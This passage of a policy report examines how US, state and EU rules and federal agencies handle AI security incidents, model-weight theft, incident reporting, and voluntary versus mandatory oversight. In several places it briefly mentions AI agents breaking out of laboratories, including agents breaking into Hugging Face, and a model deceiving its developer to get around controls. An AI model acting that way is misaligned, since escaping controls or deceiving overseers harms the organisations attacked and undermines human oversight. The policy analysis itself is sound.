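Sharing information also raises a competition law problem for the laboratories. If one tells another that its next model is alarmingly good at hacking, it reveals information about a future product. If both then delay their releases, a regulator might see an agreement between rivals to hold back supply. The antitrust exemption in the 2015 law covers information about cyber threats, which doesn't obviously include a forecast of what a model can do. The Forum responded by keeping its categories narrow and building legal safeguards into the exchange, though no court seems to have tested these measures.

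Fear of bad publicity is probably harder to eliminate by law. CISA can remove a company's name from a report, and the 2015 law exempts the report from freedom of information requests, but a laboratory with only five or six competitors is easy to identify from the details. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, AI companies disclosed some of this year's agent break-outs only after independent researchers had found them. Slow detection may explain some of those delays.

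The last common reason companies don't share threat information is that it may contain customers' secrets. The clearest evidence of an attack on a chatbot may be a conversation that includes a client's unpublished accounts. The 2015 law requires companies to remove unrelated personal details, but it doesn't override their contracts with customers, which may forbid disclosure. A company can often avoid the problem by sharing the attack method and a rewritten example. It could also add an exception for security warnings to its contracts, which is much easier to do before an incident.

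### What four sets of rules require

Binding rules avoid some of these problems, because a company that is legally required to report doesn't have to convince its lawyers that it should. The table compares four sets of these rules.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Do stolen weights count? | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as a catastrophe or a loss of control that injures someone | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case | Only if the theft results in death or bodily injury | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
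| New York's RAISE Act | A similar list of safety incidents | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Probably on the same condition, because the amended act borrows much of California's wording | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A "serious incident" involving one of the most capable general-purpose models, such as a death or serious damage to infrastructure or property | "Without undue delay" under the act, and 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes under the code, which allows five days for a serious security breach | Yes, since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026. The code is voluntary. |
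| US critical-infrastructure rule | A substantial cyber incident at a covered company, or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an incident and 24 hours for a payment | CISA | Probably, if the final rule covers the developer | No |

Incident reporting laws in California and New York target developers of the largest models. California's SB 53 applies to developers that used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, and a large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million. California exempts the reports from public records requests, which gives developers one less reason to withhold them.

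In Europe, the code of practice gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the act. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it has to follow the act's vaguer deadline and can't use the code to show that it has done so.

The American federal rule, which would implement the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), would be much broader. CISA estimated that its proposed version would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The agency missed its September 2026 target for publishing the final rule and sent it to the White House for review on 1 October. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

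The CIRCIA reporting rule was still pending on 10 November. By then, CISA had expanded its voluntary incident reporting form to ask which techniques an attacker had used from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

Whether CIRCIA will cover AI laboratories depends on the final text. AI isn't one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, but information technology is, and the leading laboratories are far too big for the small-business exemption. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that proposes resolving the question by making AI its own sector, with CISA as the lead agency.

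### A quiet theft and a break-out

The differences between these rules are clearest when a theft hurts nobody, at least at first. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a leading American model in December 2026 and uses it in secret, and the developer discovers the theft within a week. California doesn't require a report because nobody has died or been injured, New York's law hasn't taken effect, and CIRCIA has no final rule. If the developer sells the model in Europe and has signed the code, its clearest duty is to tell the EU's AI Office within five days, and it may have no equivalent duty to tell the US government.

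California's condition is hard to defend for this kind of theft. Someone may use the stolen model to hurt people a year later, when a warning is much less useful. The developer may also never learn that its model was involved. The legislature may have wanted to spare companies from reporting every suspicious login, but it could have done that by requiring a report only when someone has probably copied a substantial part of the weights.

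OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't occur in an evaluation designed to bring it out. OpenAI could dispute whether the break-in met either condition. The EU code mentions cyberattacks, but if the agents ran on a model that wasn't yet on sale in Europe, OpenAI could say the EU's AI Act didn't apply. Under CIRCIA, the duty to report would fall mainly on Hugging Face, as the victim.

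A law written for hacked companies assumes that the victim knows most about the incident, which is often untrue when an agent escapes from a laboratory. The October 2026 practices call for the laboratory to notify the government, but they are voluntary. National standards for developers' reports of safety incidents could fill this gap, and President Trump's AI task force discussed them on 12 November. Geller (2026) notes in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the group does not include CISA, the agency with the most experience of receiving such reports.

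### Records at second hand

Public databases hold most of what outsiders know about AI incidents. In the eight years to May 2026, McGregor's database collected 6,173 reports. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it. Several reports can describe the same incident, so the total isn't a count of incidents. The database is good for learning what kinds of things go wrong but much less useful for learning why, because the people who submit reports have usually read about the incident and seldom have the logs.

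Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University told NIST's workshop that without the model version, the data and the setting in which a system was used, an engineer can't tell whether another system has the same fault. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) suggests a mandatory repository under federal oversight, containing first-hand reports that officials could check and investigate. It also suggests an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers, and a register of AI systems, compiled before anything goes wrong, that investigators could link to later reports.

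Turri takes aviation as one example to follow. American airlines and pilots must report accidents, which federal investigators examine. Pilots can also confidentially report mistakes and near-misses to a separate system run by NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA's analysts can phone a pilot with questions before removing the pilot's name from the report. The two systems work side by side because pilots know which one they are writing to, and the Forum wants the same clear separation for AI.

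Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots might have misread the same type of altimeter, but very few laboratories have run a thousand agents on a hacking test, so an engineer's report of such a test could identify the laboratory. Analysts might have to withhold such reports until they had several of the same kind.

Even complete incident records wouldn't show by themselves whether AI was becoming safer. McGregor compares harm with exposure, like counting car crashes per mile driven. If reported harms double in a year while AI use quadruples, the rate of harm has halved. Developers know how much people use their models, so a mandatory repository could collect those figures too. McGregor also points out that governments use many AI systems themselves and have their own reasons to record failures. A federal agency could start recording them without waiting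 for Congress.

### How soon a company should report

The Forum warns against deadlines that assume a company has already found the cause of an incident. In the case of the 300 missing gigabytes, the developer would know the destination, dates and volume after 72 hours. It might not know whether the data included weights, and would have to guess if the form required an answer. If the guess was wrong, the agency might warn the wrong companies or none at all.

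The Forum's members would have to meet these deadlines, so they have an interest in longer ones. They are still right to object to asking for too much in the first report, but a short deadline doesn't require that. Signatories to the EU code send a brief initial report, updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. CIRCIA would also let companies add information later. In a first notice, a developer could report only that 300 gigabytes had left a server with access to the weights and that it didn't yet know what the data contained.

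The Forum also warns against definitions that are too broad, and that warning is harder to answer. Suppose one in ten of CIRCIA's 316,000 organisations filed a single report each year. CISA would receive about 87 a day, and two or three a year might concern model weights. Staff could easily miss those among the ransomware cases unless the form included a question about whether an intruder had reached a model's weights. A narrower definition would reduce the number of reports, but it could also leave out the theft itself, as California's does.

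Turri's repository and the Forum's exchange could therefore take different events. A developer would have to report a probable theft of weights, or an agent's break-in at another organisation, to the repository within a few days. It could voluntarily share a failed attack or a near-miss through the exchange, under a rule that sharing wouldn't start any legal deadline. The developer would still have to report an actual theft on time, even if it had already told the exchange.

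## What a government coordinator can promote, and its limits

A government coordinator brings companies together, advises them, tests their products and passes on information, but it mostly can't give them orders. NIST, CISA and the NSA work this way with American AI developers. Developers can already hire good security consultants, so government help is most useful when it offers something no company can buy, such as intercepted messages from foreign spies.

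### Seven kinds of help

| Measure | What government adds | Precedent | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings from classified intelligence | Knowledge of what foreign hackers are planning | The NSA shares threat information with defence contractors | A June memorandum calls for closer work with developers |
| Staff vetting | Criminal and intelligence records | FBI checks on nuclear plant workers | No public scheme for AI laboratories |
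| Testing by state-grade teams | Attack methods that no firm sells | Britain's CBEST tests of banks | Possible under the June memorandum, but no published test |
| Response kits and trained staff | A team that can go to any victim | Air accident investigators | Proposed in July 2025, with no published specification |
| Joint exercises | Officials who can rehearse their own decisions | GridEx, for power companies | CISA held two in 2024, and NIST plans more |
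| Secure hardware research | Money for products that have no buyers yet | NIST's checks on encryption products | No dedicated programme in public view |
| Purchasing rules | The government's own spending | FedRAMP, for cloud services | No known rule that requires a RAND security level |

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, the memorandum in the table, on 5 June 2026. It directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this work could include information sharing, joint testing and research, and technical support.

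An intelligence warning might start with an intercepted message in which foreign hackers discuss a laboratory's storage servers. An NSA analyst would remove anything that showed how the agency got the message, then tell the laboratory to search its logs for logins from a particular address since 3 March. But the most useful details often expose the source. If only four people knew about the 3 March login, the hackers would know that one of them had been overheard. The agency may therefore wait, or send a warning too vague to act on.

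Government vetting can find things that a private background check can't, such as an applicant's contact with a foreign intelligence officer. American nuclear plants must get an FBI check on anyone who wants unescorted access to sensitive areas. A scheme for AI laboratories could be fairly small, because RAND's example limits for SL3 would give at most 170 people at each laboratory any of its three kinds of access to the weights. But many leading researchers are foreigners whose records American officials can't easily check, and some would rather work elsewhere than submit to an investigation. Officials might also use vetting to exclude people for their opinions. Vetting could be slow, too. CISA itself had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

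A commercial team can test a laboratory by imitating a criminal gang, but it can't fully imitate a leading state, which knows of software flaws that nobody else does. In Britain's CBEST scheme, private testers attack banks using methods that intelligence suggests real attackers would choose. The NSA could run the attack on a laboratory itself, but it would be reluctant to use its best secret flaws, because the laboratory would then want them fixed. The laboratory would also be showing a spy agency how to reach its model weights. Both sides may find it easier to accept CBEST's arrangement, in which officials advise and private testers attack.

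Power companies in North America have rehearsed attacks on the grid with government officials every two years since 2011. For AI, CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommends regular exercises with companies and non-profits, a formal review after each real incident, and talks on incident response, even with adversaries. A company can rehearse its own response without help, but only officials can practise deciding whether to declassify a warning. The benefit of exercises fades when participants leave, and several of the relevant officials have changed jobs in 2026.

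Hardware research could produce a sealed device that runs a model but never outputs its weights, something RAND couldn't find in 2024. Chip makers may not design one until they have buyers, but laboratories can't place orders until the device exists. The government could pay for a prototype, have its own hackers attack it and buy the first batch for military data centres. This would take years, and taxpayers might pay for features that cloud customers would eventually have demanded from a very profitable chip industry.

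Purchasing rules look easier, since federal agencies already require cloud companies to pass a security review called FedRAMP. An agency could require developers to reach SL3 before it buys their AI. If the Financial Times is right about OpenAI and Anthropic, such a rule could immediately exclude both, so a sensible version would give suppliers a year or two to comply. The money at stake may also be too small to persuade them, since in 2025 each company offered federal agencies a year's use of its chatbot for $1.

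Officials can also use purchasing power for purposes other than security. The Defense Department has designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* describes a bitter dispute between the two over the limits Anthropic put on the use of its models. Anthropic has sued to overturn the designation. Given this dispute, a developer might reasonably wonder whether a new security requirement had another purpose.

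### What belongs in a response kit

A fly-away kit for an ordinary break-in contains laptops, spare disks, tools that copy a drive without altering it, and devices that record network traffic. Responders to an AI incident would need all of this and several things that are harder to carry.

Investigators would need a lot of storage. To collect 32 daily checkpoints of a 2-terabyte model, they would have to copy 64 terabytes, which takes about 18 hours at a gigabyte a second. They would also need software that reads prompt logs, lists an agent's credentials and checks whether anyone has altered a file of weights.

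To replay a failure hundreds of times, the team has to run the model on an isolated machine. A server with eight leading AI chips weighs about 130 kilograms and draws around 10 kilowatts, so the team can't easily bring its own. It would probably have to borrow machines from the victim or a cloud company, under an agreement that both sides had signed before the incident.

Trained people may be the scarcest resource. Keeping one specialist on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. They would need experience training or testing large models, and the laboratories compete for the same people.

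A small federal AI team could work the way air accident investigators do. The US National Transportation Safety Board sends specialists to a crash within hours, but the aircraft's manufacturer also provides engineers, because no investigator can know every aircraft. A federal AI team would also depend on the developer's engineers. It would probably be least useful at a frontier laboratory, whose staff know their own systems better than any visitor. It would be much more useful to a hospital that rents its AI model and has nobody to investigate a dangerous answer.

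A laboratory might hesitate to let such a team in, because any visitor with access to the weights could steal them and the copies taken as evidence would also need protection. The two sides could agree to keep those copies on the laboratory's premises.

No agency appears to have said publicly that it has an AI response team ready. CISA's strategy of 26 October commits the agency to removing intruders quickly but contains little about AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026). CISA must also begin a review of its core services by 25 December, so companies don't yet know which kinds of help it will keep.

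### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after Anthropic's Mythos model had proved unusually good at finding software flaws. He had called off a signing in May because he "didn't like certain aspects" of the text. Business Standard reports that officials had discussed mandatory government approval of new models, and that an earlier draft allowed 90 days to review them. The final order made review voluntary and limited it to 30 days.

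Under the order, the Treasury runs a clearinghouse for software flaws with help from the NSA and CISA. Companies and agencies use it to avoid searching for the same flaws twice, to confirm that reported flaws are real and to decide which patches are most urgent.

The agencies also have to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director uses the results and consults other officials to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Secrecy stops developers from training their models to suit the tests, and it hides which attacks worry the NSA. It also means a developer may not know in advance where the threshold is.

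The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out what a willing developer can then do:

1. It asks the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. If so, it gives the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners", such as banks and utilities.
3. It works with the government to choose those partners, who use the model to strengthen their own defences.

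Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, though some news reports describe them as coming before public release. If partners got a model on 1 September and the public got it on 1 October, the government could have it from 2 August.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 a "game changer". He argued that laboratories could fit the shorter review around their other preparations without delaying a release, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The Congressional Research Service points out that under this design a major developer may decline to take part, the threshold may leave out important models, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

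Tom's Hardware quotes a different objection from Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He fears officials could use their say over trusted partners against companies that have fallen out with the administration.

Trump promises in the order to protect American intellectual property from theft, but none of the tasks it assigns directly concerns how laboratories guard their model weights. The memorandum he signed three days later comes closer to addressing this.

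### What the agencies have carried out

| Task | Due | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Software-flaw clearinghouse | 2 July | Opened on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle |
| Cyber directives for civilian agencies | 2 July | Agencies now have three days to fix certain very dangerous flaws |
| Classified tests of hacking ability | 1 August | No public account |
| Voluntary access to new models | 1 August | Officials finished the framework in August but hadn't published it by 10 September |

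The Gold Eagle clearinghouse receives reports of security flaws through a system at Carnegie Mellon University. Software there sorts the reports and sends the important ones to analysts at the university's CERT Coordination Center, who can contact the makers of the affected products. Gold Eagle mainly coordinates this work and doesn't direct companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

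A month after the launch, specialists were doubtful. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that advises on reporting flaws, says the Carnegie Mellon centre has too few analysts. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. Alex Stamos, security chief at the company Corridor, sees no need for government involvement because the private sector is doing the job well. He would rather restore CISA, which Congress had already assigned to raise awareness of software flaws.

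The clearinghouse has a better chance of helping people decide what to fix first. Unlike a small software maker, officials know which industries foreign hackers are targeting. Dan Lorenc, whose company Chainguard runs a similar project, thinks telling people about a flaw and what to do about it is an important job for government. This could also help AI laboratories, since a thief can use an unpatched flaw in ordinary software to reach model weights. Moussouris wants the Treasury to establish a baseline now, because otherwise nobody will be able to tell whether Gold Eagle helped.

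Officials finished the access framework in August but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House still hadn't released it. Developers attended a meeting about the framework and may know what it contains, but a hospital that might be a trusted partner can't look up the terms.

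The administration has also restricted models without using the framework. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration placed an export control ban on Anthropic, which it later lifted, and asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model. Developers will probably consider this when deciding whether to volunteer their next models.

### The government as a target

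Developers often give NIST's centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed so testers can look for national security risks, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Experts from other agencies may join these tests. A spy who got into the testing system could find several companies' unreleased models in a more dangerous form than the public versions.

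The risk is much smaller if testers query the model on the developer's servers than if they receive the weights, because the developer can close a stolen account but can't recall stolen weights. Trump's order requires suitable protection against hackers and insiders but doesn't specify where the weights must stay.

Suppose five laboratories each have a 5% chance of having their best model stolen in a year, and each gives a copy to the same agency, which also has a 5% risk. Each model's chance of theft rises to almost 10%, and one break-in at the agency could expose all five. The agency would need much better security than the laboratories to keep this added risk small.

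American agencies have lost sensitive material before. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken records from background investigations of 21.5 million people. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the NSA, and criminals soon used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. The OPM theft is a warning especially for staff vetting, because a foreign spy who stole a central file on everyone with access to model weights would know whom to approach.

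Gold Eagle creates a similar problem with software flaws. Moussouris calls a central store of unpatched flaws a "juicy target", since a thief could get them all without breaking into a thousand software projects. The clearinghouse could reduce the damage by deleting technical details once a patch is widely installed, but its analysts need the details of newly reported flaws, which are the most valuable to a thief.

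For most tests, it is probably safest to leave the weights with the developer and have officials test them there. Some classified tests may not allow this, because the questions could reveal what the government knows about weapons. In those cases, the developer could bring the model to a secure government site on a sealed machine and take it back afterwards.

### Who does what

| Agency | Main role | Whom it can order | Capacity |
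|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, at NIST | Tests models and develops guidance | Nobody | About $10 million a year and no permanent director |
| NSA | Judges which models are covered and gathers foreign intelligence | Mainly operators of military and intelligence systems | Classified |
| CISA | Defends civilian agencies and advises critical infrastructure | Civilian federal agencies | Nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025 |
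| Treasury | Leads Gold Eagle | Banks on some matters, though it can also impose sanctions | No specific request for clearinghouse money in fiscal 2027 |

CAISI had completed more than 40 model evaluations by May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to tests. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the centre lacked the staff and computing power of the big technology companies (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

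The centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its annual budget of $10 million is less certain, because the figure comes from Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an unsigned summary of the same story. If that figure is right, a year's budget would rent 20,000 AI chips for about ten days at $2 an hour each.

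Staff at the centre have also been reporting informally to the White House. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need for this. The move could get urgent findings to decision-makers sooner. Critics worry that officials might soften findings that embarrass a favoured company, and a developer out of favour might tell the centre less. A year earlier, CNAS had recommended giving the centre more money and making it the government's lead agency for AI risks.

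CISA has lost far more people. The White House's 2026 budget proposed cutting the agency from 3,732 posts to 2,649, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. On 25 November the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to hire over 400 more, MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reports. The next 400 hires would make up about two-fifths of the shortfall of nearly 1,000 if that figure already accounts for the first 200. If it doesn't, the two groups together would make up about three-fifths.

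New staff won't immediately replace the experience that CISA lost. David Stern, the main person behind its programme for warning organisations about ransomware, was among those who left, according to Greig (2026) in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. Such a programme depends on people at companies trusting a particular caller enough to act on a warning at night.

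The Treasury has experience with banks, some of which were early users of Mythos, but Moussouris says it has neither the mission nor the relationships to coordinate software repairs. Trump's order provided no new money, so the department has to run the clearinghouse from its existing budget.

### If someone stole weights tomorrow

No public document appears to name a single agency to lead the response to a theft of model weights. The closest is a 2016 presidential directive on serious cyberattacks, which doesn't seem to have been withdrawn. Under it, the FBI leads the search for the attacker, CISA leads technical help for the victim, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads the intelligence work. For a major incident, the agencies form a group to coordinate all three efforts.

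The developer would probably call the FBI first, which would work reasonably well for handling the break-in but less well for handling the stolen copy of the model. Someone would have to judge what the model could do without its safeguards, warn the people most at risk and decide how much to tell the public. CAISI or the NSA might have tested the model, and the Treasury's clearinghouse could speed up patches for flaws the model might find, but none of them has public instructions to take charge.

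Several agencies could be the coordinator. CNAS wants NIST's centre to lead on AI risks, while the proposal to make AI a critical infrastructure sector would put CISA in charge of that sector. In practice, the decision might go to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who leads the president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. He has also been filling in as National Cyber Director since November, after Trump removed Sean Cairncross, according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026). Trump has nominated Kirsten Davies for that post, but the Senate hasn't confirmed her.

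With one person in three posts, decisions could be quick when he is available, but few people could take over when he isn't. The arrangement will change if Davies is confirmed. The task force has 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027 if the time runs from Trump's announcement. Its charter includes recommending ways to strengthen the federal response to incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The task force could usefully name a lead for cases of stolen weights and a deputy for when the lead is away.

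### Asking or ordering

Voluntary arrangements are quick to set up. Officials finished the access framework about two months after Trump's order, while CISA's mandatory reporting rule is still pending more than four years after Congress asked for it. Voluntary arrangements are also easier to change than mandatory rules, which matters because a test of hacking ability can be out of date within months.

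Voluntary testing may make developers more honest with officials. An engineer who thinks an official might fine her company will probably bring a lawyer and answer only the questions asked. In a voluntary test, she can admit that a safeguard doesn't work and ask for help. Five large developers have agreed to testing that no law requires, which is good evidence that companies will cooperate but weaker evidence that they will tell officials about their worst problems.

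Members of the administration also argue that binding rules could make the country lose its lead. Cairncross warned against overregulation in October, while he was still National Cyber Director (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, says that slowing American companies wouldn't stop foreign rivals. This is a reasonable objection to a long approval process, but not to rules that are easy to follow, such as keeping weights off laptops.

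The economic case for binding rules is that a developer will tend to spend too little on security whenever others bear most of the loss from a theft. As an invented example, suppose a theft would cost a developer $200 million and everyone else $800 million. Better security would cost the developer $30 million a year and cut the annual chance of theft from 15% to 5%. This would reduce the developer's expected losses by only $20 million a year, so the developer has no financial reason to spend the money. But it would reduce the combined expected losses of the developer and the public by $100 million a year.

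CNAS also expects voluntary information sharing to become less adequate as companies have more to lose from openness. A laboratory that finds that its next model can hack into banks has good reason to tell the government, but also to finish its sales negotiations first. A voluntary scheme neither penalizes it for waiting three weeks nor rewards a rival that reports at once.

Some members of both parties support binding rules. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing. Kupor has suggested a middle option, in which outside auditors report to a company's board while officials can check the results and take enforcement action. "We're not just going to sit around and wait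 for the companies", he said in an interview described in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

A mandate wouldn't solve the staffing problem. If Congress required every leading laboratory to reach SL3, someone would have to inspect them, and a centre with $10 million a year and no permanent director couldn't do it well. Companies would then learn to comply only on paper. Congress would need to provide inspectors as well as the rule, or let accredited private firms do the inspections under official supervision.

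A government can require some measures by law and leave others voluntary. Officials can check fairly easily whether a developer reported a probable theft on time or allowed an outside team to test its security, so those duties are suited to legal requirements. Technical advice, early warnings about attackers and discussions of a model's unexplained behaviour depend more on candour, and the government would probably learn less if it made them compulsory.

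CNAS recommends keeping the voluntary approach for now while preparing a plan to make testing and information sharing compulsory if that approach fails. The plan would need to define failure, for example as a leading developer refusing a test or hiding a theft for a month. Otherwise, officials could keep giving companies more time.
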